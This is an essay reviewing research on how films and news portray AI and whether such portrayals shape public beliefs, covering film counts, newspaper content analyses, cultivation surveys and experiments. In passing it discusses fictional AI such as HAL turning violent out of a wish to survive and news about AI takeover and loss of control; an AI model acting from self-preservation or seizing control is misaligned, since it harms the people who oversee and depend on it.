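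Maynard worked with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language model Claude. He directed the research and checked each step, and he described Claude as a "not-always-reliable research assistant". He had started the project after Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction for teaching its models to act "evil", which made using Claude slightly awkward. He acknowledged other limits too: the categories are subjective, so another person might sort the films differently, and the work is not yet up to the standard of a published study. He also gave a small independent film the same weight as a blockbuster, though he noted that a dystopian Hollywood hit probably has far more influence.

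Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a much larger sample. Its author trained a model to find the AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and classify each as friend or foe. Nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films had such a character. About half of the characters were villains, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. This is compatible with Maynard's falling share of dystopias, since a film can have an AI villain without being dystopian. The author was wrong to interpret the result as a 50% chance, according to Hollywood, that AI will seek our annihilation, because a villain may, for example, betray one astronaut without threatening humanity.

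The choice of films matters at least as much as the questions. Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for all films dealing with AI and found 113, far fewer than in a sample of every film with a robot in it. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, came closer to weighting by audience because he included only films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes. He associated the live-action dystopias among them with pessimism about technology. That fits Maynard's suspicion about blockbusters, but the sample had only nine films, and his analysis was interpretive rather than quantitative. Oliveira and Yadollahi (2024), in *Robots in movies*, analysed 34 popular films and franchises and found robots at two extremes, remarkably sociable or violent, with the sociable ones slightly more common.

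The film evidence doesn't show that cinema depicts only killer machines. But the large counts weight every title equally, regardless of how many people watched it, so audiences could still be seeing mostly killer machines.

### Bodies, minds and motives

Films can misrepresent AI in tone, by making it look better or worse than it is, or in features, by giving it properties it lacks, such as a metal body, a conscious mind or a hatred of people. Even if films were as hopeful and as frightening as the technology warrants, they could still give people the wrong idea of what it is like.

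Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, examined 134 films with an IMDb score above 5 and found 108 different robots, counting a robot that returns in sequels only once. Of these, 74 were humanoid, and 63 of the 74 contained metal, whereas most real social robots are made of plastic. The tone was often friendly, and 49 of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants were loyal to their owners. The films were nearly all in English and mostly from the United States and Western Europe, so these figures are weak evidence about cinema elsewhere.

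Saffari and colleagues also found that 68 of the 74 humanoid robots could interact with people at an almost human level. They treated this as a gap between fiction and reality, noting that engineers still could not match the language abilities of fictional robots from half a century earlier. Chatbots have since closed much of that gap, at least in conversation. Because of this progress, the talking machines in old films, which looked like a distortion in 2021, now look like a fairly good forecast.

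In written science fiction, friendly machines with minds are common. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, asked Japanese experts on the genre to choose 115 fictional AIs, of which 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Two experts scored each AI from 0 to 1 on features such as friendliness, consciousness and human shape, with a kappa of 0.86. A computer then sorted the AIs into four groups:

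| Group | Number | Friendliness | Consciousness | Human shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Buddies, such as intelligent vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Across all 115, friendliness averages about 0.73 and consciousness about 0.72. The danger the Future of Life Institute describes does not depend on consciousness, so a reader who waits for machines to become conscious before worrying may be watching for the wrong sign.

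These averages describe the variety of fictional AI better than its frequency. The experts selected for diversity and uniqueness, and when several AIs were alike, they kept the original. A hundred similar killer robots would therefore appear as a single entry, although repetition matters most for cultivation. Osawa and colleagues also warned that their choices favoured Japanese and American work.

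Experts asked about AI stories tend to recall a narrow range of them. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly described humanoid robots, often in words such as "disturbing" and "killing", and they named *The Terminator* more than any other example. But the availability heuristic suggests that the stories people recall most easily need not be the most common, so interviews are a poor substitute for counting the stories.

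A fictional machine's motives are harder to code than its physical form. Saffari and colleagues linked HAL's violence in *2001* to a desire to survive, while Osawa and colleagues classed HAL as a "buddy", a group whose members sometimes go out of control because human orders put them in a dilemma. A study that recorded only "villain" would group HAL with a robot that enjoys killing, even though AI researchers take conflicting instructions much more seriously than robot sadism. A useful coding scheme would record whether a dangerous machine acts from hatred, self-defence, a badly chosen goal or a malfunction.

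It would also record who wins. Maynard classified an AI as a risk if the film mainly presents it as threatening, "even when ultimately defeated". That is sensible for measuring tone, but it puts a war that people win at the end of the film in the same category as a quiet takeover that they never notice. Bostrom's complaint about good stories was that studios prefer the first kind of plot.

### Newspapers before ChatGPT

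*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found that optimistic articles about AI in *The New York Times* outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and to mark particular hopes and fears.

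The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it nevertheless more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of this fear in three decades, so the increase began from a very small base. They accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes removed the errors but lost 41% of the genuine cases. The looser rule probably also let in some false mentions of losing control, but those would explain the increase only if they had become more common over time.

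*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analyzed a random sample of 399 articles from the 2,485 on AI that it found in five large newspapers from 2009 to 2018. The sample was proportional to the number of articles from each newspaper in each year. Three graduate students coded the articles after reaching an intercoder reliability of 0.8 on 40 test articles. Benefits appeared in 52.9% of the articles and risks in 47.6%. Business was the most common main topic. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, and science fiction was the main topic of 15.

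The newspapers described risks such as misuse and job losses more specifically than any of the benefits, but they were vague about how AI might end humanity. Readers might naturally have filled that gap with a scene from a film, though a content analysis can't show whether any did.

Garvey and Maskal tested the complaint that news about AI is negatively biased by using sentiment analysis, software that scores the emotional tone of text. Kelley and colleagues report that the results did not support the complaint. Javaheri and colleagues found something similar for robots. They scored about 17,000 items from Google News and Bing News using lists of positive and negative words, and all the resulting groups of articles were neutral or positive. Posts on Twitter also included a negative group.

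Word lists are a crude way to measure how AI is portrayed. "A brilliant, powerful system could outwit its makers" contains several positive words but describes a threat. Fast and Horvitz used human raters partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not measure optimism about the future. Still, the studies with human coders also found more positive coverage than negative, so the software probably does not explain the whole result.

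The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research that finds much of the coverage too trusting, although technologists have often complained in private that it is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Chuan and colleagues' figures help explain how coverage could become too trusting. Almost 65% of the articles they studied cited someone from a company, and only 29% cited a scientist.

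The technologists' impression of news coverage may come from the pictures. Yann LeCun and the Future of Life Institute objected to photographs of Terminators, and the Reuters Institute's article acknowledges that newspapers do use them. All these news studies coded only words, so an upbeat report on medical software would count as positive even if it ran under a picture of a metal skull. Testing the complaint would require coding the images separately.

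### After ChatGPT

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* used an automated analysis of 3,098 articles covering about a decade and found that news about AI was already becoming more critical before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compared 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning US outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, largely because they worried that it would magnify social biases.

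Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI harms the news covered from January 2022 to October 2024. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every harm an article attributed to AI. The model found harms in 12,385 articles, about 40%, and sorted the harms into seven categories from a list of AI risks compiled at MIT. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted themselves, it scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

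The most common worries were fairly ordinary. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic and environmental harms, 31% covered deliberate misuse, and 20% covered unsafe or unreliable systems. This last category includes everyday chatbot failures as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that were not robust, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and losing control of civilisation.

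Both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had also come to worry about bias. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 25% from left-leaning ones, partly because conservative writers accused chatbots of favouring the left. Researchers who coded these articles only as "worried about bias" would have missed that the two sides had nearly opposite worries.

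Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, since many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their sample therefore represents free news better than news as a whole. They also didn't count benefits, so their figures can't be used to tell whether coverage was negative on balance. Their 40% and Chuan and colleagues' 48% are both far below Huang's 90%, but Huang may have been thinking of podcasts, social media and his fellow executives, which these studies did not cover.

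The newest comparison gives some support to the claim that news coverage is too cautious about AI. *The Many Morals of AI*, published in October 2026, compares North American news stories about AI with those from the rest of the world and identifies a "cautionary bias" in the North American ones. But the North American stories could be more cautious than the others without being more cautious than the facts warrant, because coverage elsewhere may be too relaxed.

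### What accurate coverage would look like

To call coverage distorted, researchers need an independent standard for what undistorted coverage would contain, and most of these studies don't have one. If a study finds that 48% of articles mention risks, newspapers could be exaggerating the dangers of AI, playing them down or reporting them correctly. An even split between good and bad news isn't a suitable standard either, because accurate coverage of some subjects, such as asbestos, would be mostly about risks.

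Expert opinion is one possible standard for judging what films and news say about AI. The designer Chris Noessel tried this for films in his Untold AI project, introduced in Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018). He compared a list of lessons that viewers might take from science fiction about AI with a list of what computer scientists say in manifestos about the real technology, and looked for items that appeared on only one list. He later turned the comparison into mock awards. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI video*, a film gained a point for each lesson that matched the scientists' concerns and lost five for spreading a distracting myth, and he multiplied the total by the film's score from critics.

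Noessel's method can identify subjects that films leave out, which counting happy and sad endings can't do. But it relies on manifestos, which people write to persuade and which list concerns without giving their probabilities. A better version would have a broad panel of experts rate the likelihood and severity of twenty scenarios, then compare the ratings with how often each scenario appears in films or news. The experts would still disagree, and their ratings would become outdated, as Yoshua Bengio's answers did.

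An investigator could compare the mix of harms in the news with the mix in the AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. But many of the database's sources are newspaper articles, as Allaham and colleagues note. If journalists ignore some kind of harm, it will be missing from both, and the coverage will look accurate. Court records, hospital reports and compulsory disclosures by companies would be more independent of the news. No incident record can show how much attention a danger deserves before it first occurs, and a database of failures contains nothing about benefits.

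Forecasts can give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, but they don't determine how much news coverage those events should get. Suppose forecasters give a 1% chance to a disaster that would kill eight billion people, and are certain that ordinary AI errors will kill 10,000 over the same period. An editor who allocates space by probability should print one article about the disaster for every hundred about the errors. An editor who allocates it by expected deaths, 80 million against 10,000, should print 8,000 about the disaster for every one about the errors. Both editors use the same forecast, and neither has a fact wrong. Anyone who claims that a newspaper covers extinction too much therefore has to defend a rule for allocating coverage as well as a probability.

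Features are easier to check than tone, because many of them concern systems that already exist. The most capable AI systems, for example, do not have humanoid bodies, and the people who build chatbots can check a news story's description of how a chatbot works. Critics can therefore have solid evidence that portraying AI as a metal skeleton is inaccurate, even while nobody agrees on how frightened the public should be.

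## Comparing people who see more and less AI media

If films make people afraid of AI, people who have watched many of them should be more afraid than people who have watched few, and researchers can check this with a survey. They ask how often each person watches science fiction or follows the news, ask what the person expects from AI, and see whether the answers go together. Young men, for example, may both watch more science fiction and feel differently about technology, so researchers usually apply a regression, which in its simplest form is:

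belief = *a* + *b* × viewing + *c* × age + *d* × education + ... + error

The number *b* is the estimated difference in belief between two people who are one step apart in viewing but alike in age, education and everything else in the equation. The estimate can be badly wrong if the survey left out something important.

A panel survey interviews the same people at least twice, which allows researchers to add each person's earlier opinion:

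later belief = *a* + *b* × earlier viewing + *e* × earlier belief + ... + error

Now *b* shows whether heavy viewers changed their minds more than light viewers who started with the same opinion. Suppose a woman watches *The Terminator* because she is already worried about AI. In an ordinary survey she would look like evidence that the film frightens people, but in a panel her worry is already part of her earlier belief. But a panel can detect only changes between interviews. If science fiction changed a man's mind at fifteen and the panel first interviews him at forty-five, the whole effect will already be part of his starting opinion.

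George Gerbner and Larry Gross introduced cultivation theory in the 1970s, and researchers have since compared heavy and light viewers hundreds of times, mostly on subjects other than AI, such as crime. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) combined five decades of this work in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found an average correlation of about 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, between people's viewing and their beliefs. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so viewing accounted for about 1% of the differences in what people believed.

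If half of a population are heavy viewers and half hold some belief, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55 of every 100 heavy viewers hold it, compared with 45 of every 100 light viewers. A gap of ten percentage points could matter a great deal in a referendum. But it explains almost nothing about one person's opinion, since we would expect 45 of those 55 heavy viewers to hold the belief even if they watched as little as the light viewers. Combining hundreds of surveys can't remove an error that most of them share.

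### Surveys about AI

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Respondents ticked the things they thought AI could do. About 51% ticked "replace human jobs" and 19% ticked "take over the world". The 560 respondents who ticked entertainment media as a source of information about AI were no more likely than the others to think AI could take over the world, the belief that critics of Hollywood usually worry about.

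However, people who got information from entertainment were more likely to think that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, as were people who got it from the news. Films seem unlikely to have taught their viewers about unemployment but not about robot uprisings. A simpler explanation is that some people tick more boxes than others, and both questions let respondents tick as many as they liked.

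Nader and colleagues then compared people who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically with people who disagreed. Of the 455 who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found them unrealistic. The odds ratio (the odds of holding the belief in the first group divided by the odds in the second) is 1.3.

The published p-value for this result is .005, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong only once in 200 surveys. But these four numbers give a chi-square, the usual test statistic for such a table, of about 1.7 and a p-value of about .19. Chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one survey in five. The likeliest reason for the mismatch is that the published test included people who were undecided about realism. Subtracting the two groups from the survey's totals leaves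 592 other respondents, who were presumably undecided:

| Thought AI could... | Portrayals realistic (455) | Portrayals unrealistic (175) | Everyone else (592) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 24% | 19% | 15% |
| Replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 43% |
| Run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 37% |

A test of all three groups does give a significant result for takeover, mainly because people who found the portrayals realistic ticked it more often than everyone else. But everyone else also ticked fewer boxes about jobs and surveillance, so they may just have been less interested in the subject. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that people who find fictional AI realistic are more likely to believe in a takeover than people who find it unrealistic.

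The link with affection was much stronger. Among those with a definite opinion, 42% of the people who found the portrayals realistic thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future, which doesn't fit the idea that taking films seriously makes people pessimistic.

Judging a film realistic also differs from having watched it, because a person's existing views of AI may cause the judgement. Someone who already expects an AI takeover has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic, and someone fond of a chatbot has a reason to say the same of *Her*, in which a man falls in love with one. Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which only one participant called doomsday scenarios like the one in *The Terminator* realistic. That participant expected something quite unlike the film,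 an accident in which a very capable but narrow AI destroys the world while trying to "optimize some product".

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) is the best of these surveys for judging cause and effect because it used a panel. The researchers interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reinterviewed 1,205 of them about six months later. Their main analysis of change used the 1,017 people with complete answers. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They controlled for party, religion, education, trust in scientists' authority and many other traits.

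People who watched more science fiction were not significantly more or less supportive of AI in March, and their support did not change significantly more or less than other people's by the autumn. For each step up a four-level viewing scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, the change in support was an estimated 0.02 points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.08 per step. Between the rarest and most frequent viewers, the difference in change could therefore be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.2 points. The panel results don't rule out a small effect, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that half a year of science fiction turns its audience sharply against AI.

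Following technology news did predict change. Each step up the same scale went with a gain of 0.10 points, or about 0.3 points between the least and most frequent followers. Brewer and colleagues also coded 114 stories about AI from major American newspapers and television news, and found that 55% presented it as social progress while 33% presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology with catastrophic or uncontrollable effects. People who followed the news moved toward the more common message. This fits the meta-analysis, in which news had large effects compared with other kinds of programme.

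When Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI, however, 13% gave a Pandora's box answer and only 9% gave a social progress answer, the reverse of the pattern in the news. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to give a Pandora's box answer, but they were more likely to mention science fiction itself. Overall, 11% of respondents mentioned it, though only 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive of AI as everyone else, which suggests that a film can be the first thing someone thinks of without much affecting their opinion.

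The average could still hide opposite effects on different people. Among regular followers of technology news, frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI than non-viewers (2.89 versus 2.30). But among frequent viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 versus 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggested that this may be because people talk more about menacing machines than helpful ones.

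These interactions, or effects that depend on one another, were statistically significant, but together they raised the share of variation that the model explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%. The large gaps are also predictions for people at the extremes, and few respondents watched science fiction nearly every day. The link with news also depended on the other habits, and it almost disappeared among people who rarely watched science fiction or talked about technology.

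The panel's biggest limitation for judging distorted priors is that it measures support for AI rather than how likely people think particular outcomes are. Someone can favour AI research and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, perhaps because she thinks research is the best way to reduce that risk. A film might double her estimate without changing any of her answers about funding or bans.

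### Robots, uploaded minds and edited genes

The clearest sign of a link between fiction and fear comes from *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019). Horstmann and Krämer showed 433 people online a list of 16 films and series and asked which robots they remembered from them. On average, participants knew roughly nine of the 25 robots. The researchers sorted most of the robots into those that participants generally saw as good, such as WALL-E and R2-D2, and those they saw as bad, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminators. They then measured agreement with 12 statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans."

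The more bad robots people knew, the more they expected robots to become a threat. Each additional bad robot was associated with an increase of about 0.08 points on a five-point scale, so someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who knew none. Knowledge of good and bad robots, contact with real ones and exposure to reports about them together explained only about 5% of the variation in these expectations, though that is more than a typical cultivation study finds.

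The order of the questions may have inflated the result. All participants answered the questions about films first, including one about how far real robots would come to resemble the fictional ones. They then judged statements that Horstmann and Krämer had based on common science fiction plots. Someone who has just been remembering HAL and the Terminators may well answer with them in mind, or guess what the researchers are looking for. Horstmann and Krämer acknowledged that the fixed order might have affected the answers. Asking half of the participants about their expectations first would have shown how much the order mattered.

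Knowing of bad robots also did not clearly predict general anxiety about humanlike robots. The best predictor was technical affinity, or enthusiasm for electronic devices, which went with less anxiety. If the link with threat is real, it seems to concern specific plots rather than a general dislike of robots.

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, avoided part of this problem by asking about real robots first. She had 410 Americans describe what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works before naming as many fictional robots as they could, up to nine. They then watched a video of Ray, a real humanoid robot. Their descriptions were mostly about performing tasks, being programmed and resembling or serving humans. The number of fictional robots they could name predicted neither these descriptions nor their reactions to Ray. This is weak evidence against cultivation, because the published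 statistics imply that these two tests used only about 49 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

Banks did find a weak link between people's feelings about fictional robots and their feelings about Ray, in an analysis that used nearly the whole sample. Those who remembered good, sympathetic characters were more likely to trust him and to accept an invitation to work with him. The two sets of ratings shared about 7% of their variation. Banks suggested that people use their sympathy for characters such as WALL-E as a rule of thumb for judging real robots. But some people may be kinder to all robots, fictional or real, and would have trusted Ray even if they had never seen a film.

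Surveys about other technologies give some idea of whether science fiction makes people fearful in general. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a human mind into a computer. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing the technology, even though television has sometimes made it look horrible, as in a *Black Mirror* episode where a man keeps uploaded minds as virtual servants. On a scale from 0 to 4, support rose by 0.31 points for each of three steps in viewing frequency, or about 0.9 points between the least and most frequent viewers.

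The frequent viewers supported mind uploading more, but they were not significantly more likely to think that anyone would develop it. Measuring only support would therefore have revealed little about their expectations. People who felt absorbed in science fiction stories did think the technology somewhat more likely, which suggests that hours of viewing may be a poor measure of how much a story affects someone. But the researchers surveyed people only once. Although few people are likely to have chosen their television programmes because of their views on mind uploading, a general love of futuristic technology could explain both the viewing and the support.

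By contrast, in a survey of 1,600 American adults about human genome editing in the winter of 2016–17, people who paid more attention to science fiction saw greater risks in changing human genes but also greater benefits. Researchers who had asked about only one of these might have concluded that science fiction just makes people fear the technology, or just makes them favor it. Fans may have had more to say on both sides because they had thought more about the subject.

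Attention to science fiction had no overall link with a separate measure of concern about gene editing, such as the worry that it "messes with nature". But liberals who followed science fiction closely were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who followed it closely were less concerned than other conservatives. Cultivation researchers call this mainstreaming, where heavy viewing brings groups with different starting points closer together, and it could also happen with views on AI.

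None of the surveys supports a simple rule that more science fiction means more fear. Pintér (2026) reviewed English-language research up to 2025 in the Hungarian paper *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* and similarly concluded that science fiction's influence on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

The surveys of Nader, Brewer, Banks and their colleagues, and of Horstmann and Krämer, also all predate ChatGPT. Cultivation should be strongest where people have no experience of their own, and in 2020 few people had talked to a capable AI. Many people now use one every day, which may weaken the influence of films by giving them something to compare with HAL. Daily use could also strengthen that influence, because a machine that holds a conversation is much more like HAL than a search engine was.

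### Who chooses to watch

Self-selection, in which people choose their media because of beliefs or traits they already have, can make a frightening film look reassuring. Suppose technology enthusiasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while everyone else puts it at 20%. Only the enthusiasts see a film about a machine uprising, and it raises their estimate to 15%. In a survey afterwards, viewers' estimates are still five percentage points lower than non-viewers'. An investigator who attributed that difference to the film would wrongly conclude that it had made viewers less worried.

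Horstmann and Krämer found that people with greater technical affinity were less anxious about robots and had more experience of them, on a measure that combined real contact, media reports and fictional characters. A study that doesn't account for technical affinity may well underestimate any fear that fiction causes.

The usual remedy is to compare enthusiasts who saw the film with enthusiasts who didn't. This works only if the survey measures the right trait, and it can also remove some of the film's real effect. Suppose *Star Trek* made a girl love technology, and she supports AI thirty years later for that reason. If researchers control for her love of technology, they will conclude that *Star Trek* had no effect on her, because its effect came through that love. Brewer and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they controlled for people's reliance on technology and trust in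 scientific authority, both of which a lifetime of television might have influenced. No choice of controls would satisfy everyone, so it helps to see the results with and without them.

A panel study deals with some of this by accounting for earlier beliefs, but it can't rule out a trait that affects both what people watch and how their opinions later change. For example, technology enthusiasts might have grown fonder of AI during 2020 whatever they watched. The same applies to the news result. People who follow technology news nearly every day may have become more supportive because of the news, or because they tend to warm to new technology as they hear more about it from any source.

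### What people remember watching

Few people know how much science fiction they watch, and "a few times a week" covers someone who watches *Star Trek* as well as someone who watches *The Terminator*. Random mistakes of this kind make a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of viewing measure × reliability of belief measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than error. If a question about viewing has a reliability of 0.5 and a question about belief has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.16 will appear as about 0.10, and the share of variation explained will fall from about 2.5% to 1%. Poor memory of viewing could therefore hide more than half of the variation explained, but it can't make a large effect look small unless the measures are very unreliable.

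If people's mistakes in recalling what they watched depend on their beliefs about AI, those mistakes can create a correlation where there is none. A man who worries about robots may remember the murderous ones more easily, and so report knowing more bad robots than a calmer man who had seen the same films. Horstmann and Krämer's list of titles made remembering easier than Banks's blank page did, but neither method verified what people had watched. Viewing records from streaming services would be better evidence, and researchers could match them to each title's content instead of treating all science fiction as the same.

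### When nearly everyone has seen the films

Even perfect viewing records would not solve the problem that almost everyone already knows stories about AI. Most respondents to the CBS survey that Kelley and colleagues cite had seen at least one well-known AI film, and many of the rest must have picked up the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes, newspaper pictures or friends.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same difficulty in medicine in 1985. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he argued, researchers comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most cases, but it couldn't explain why one person got cancer and another didn't, because everyone smoked the same amount.

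Suppose that, without films, everyone would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and that hearing about Skynet even once raises this to 15%. If everyone has heard of Skynet, heavy and light viewers will both say 15%. The correlation between viewing and belief will be zero, although films have tripled everyone's estimate. Even if a few people had never heard of Skynet and still said 5%, a survey that asks how often people watch science fiction would group them with people who saw *The Terminator* once in 1991 and have avoided the genre since.

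Cultivation researchers have long used a version of this argument to defend their small correlations. Light viewers live among heavy viewers, so comparing the two groups understates television's effect on both. This is a fair reason not to treat Brewer and colleagues' result as proof that films have no effect. Their panel tests the narrower question of whether watching more science fiction makes a further difference to American adults who already know the usual plots.

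The argument doesn't establish the size or direction of the hidden effect, though. Films might have made everyone more afraid of AI, or they might have made everyone find the danger slightly ridiculous, and surveys of individuals would look the same in both cases. These surveys therefore can't support or refute the claim that Hollywood has frightened the whole public. Pintér describes an argument by Jenny Kitzinger, who studied how scientists and policymakers talk about science fiction. She concluded that they use it as an alibi, blaming it for public fears about technology so that they can dismiss those fears without a serious debate. Blaming science fiction is especially convenient when its effect is too widespread for surveys to measure.

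To detect a shift in belief that everyone shares, researchers need to study people with different exposure, such as those in countries with different films. A survey of one country can still show whether people who watch more hold different beliefs, and for AI that difference appears to be small. To test whether viewing causes the difference, researchers have to assign what people watch.

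## Randomised experiments with stories, headlines and articles

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who reads or watches what. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin to decide whether each one reads an article about AI wiping out humanity or an article about gardening. The two groups will then have nearly equal numbers of technology enthusiasts, habitual worriers and fans of *The Terminator*, and of people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups give clearly different answers to questions about AI, the articles are almost certainly the reason.

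Random assignment can't undo what people have already seen, though, so an experiment measures only the effect of adding one more story or article to a lifetime of them.

### Designing a fair test

Researchers have to decide what the control group reads. If it reads nothing while the other group reads about an AI catastrophe, any difference in their beliefs could come from the catastrophe or just from having spent time thinking about AI. Giving the control group a dull article about AI would remove the second explanation. If one group reads a short story about an AI disaster and the other reads an article about gardening, either the disaster or the storytelling might have changed people's minds. To separate the two, a third group has to read a news report of the same disaster.

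Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Someone who reads five headlines about extinction and is then asked about extinction can easily guess what the study is about. Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the question among others, waiting a week before asking it, or giving the control group a text that makes the desired answer just as easy to guess.

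Most experimenters ask about attitudes, such as whether people support AI research. These questions are easy to answer, but, like those in Brewer and colleagues' panel, they can miss a change in how likely people think a catastrophe is. Asking for a probability comes closer to measuring a prior. The drawback is that people's probabilities vary enormously, so it takes a large sample to detect a change in the average. The usual formula for two equal groups is:

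people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), percentage forecasts by AI researchers and members of the public had standard deviations of about 25 to 29 points. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a shift of three percentage points takes 2 × 7.84 × (25/3)², or about 1,090 people per group. An experiment with 100 people per group can reliably detect only shifts of about ten points. If it finds nothing, a three-point shift is still quite possible, and a shift of that size would matter to someone who started at 5%.

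Asking everyone for a probability beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones brings it down to about 560 per group. But someone who has just written down 10% may stick to it to look consistent. An average shift of three points could also mean either that everyone moved by three points or that one reader in ten moved by thirty.

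Careful researchers also preregister their experiments, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report only the one that changed. Even with preregistration, a researcher who tests 69 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold should expect three or four to look true by chance. Researchers can correct for this by adjusting the p-values, so that each result needs stronger evidence to count as statistically significant.

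### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Ryan Calo's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, testing 69 hypotheses and correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

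The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This wording is ambiguous, because someone could reasonably become surer that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking that one will happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

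They found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what Calo feared. In the second, one result was in the direction he feared. Readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of .051. In the third and largest experiment, the estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction and not significant. Whatever they had read, people generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

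These results are good evidence against distraction among individual readers. However, people rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so they have to choose which risks to address, and individual ratings can't settle that part of Calo's complaint.

Campaigners care more about which messages make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest. People may have believed in the danger but seen nothing they could do about it, so the result doesn't mean they found extinction improbable.

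### Longer articles and expert forecasts

Full articles can change attitudes more than a line or two of text. In May 2024, researchers gave some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and others an equally long one on its risks, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. The control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with the control group, readers of the benefits article were 0.40 points more positive, and readers of the risks article were 0.80 points more negative.

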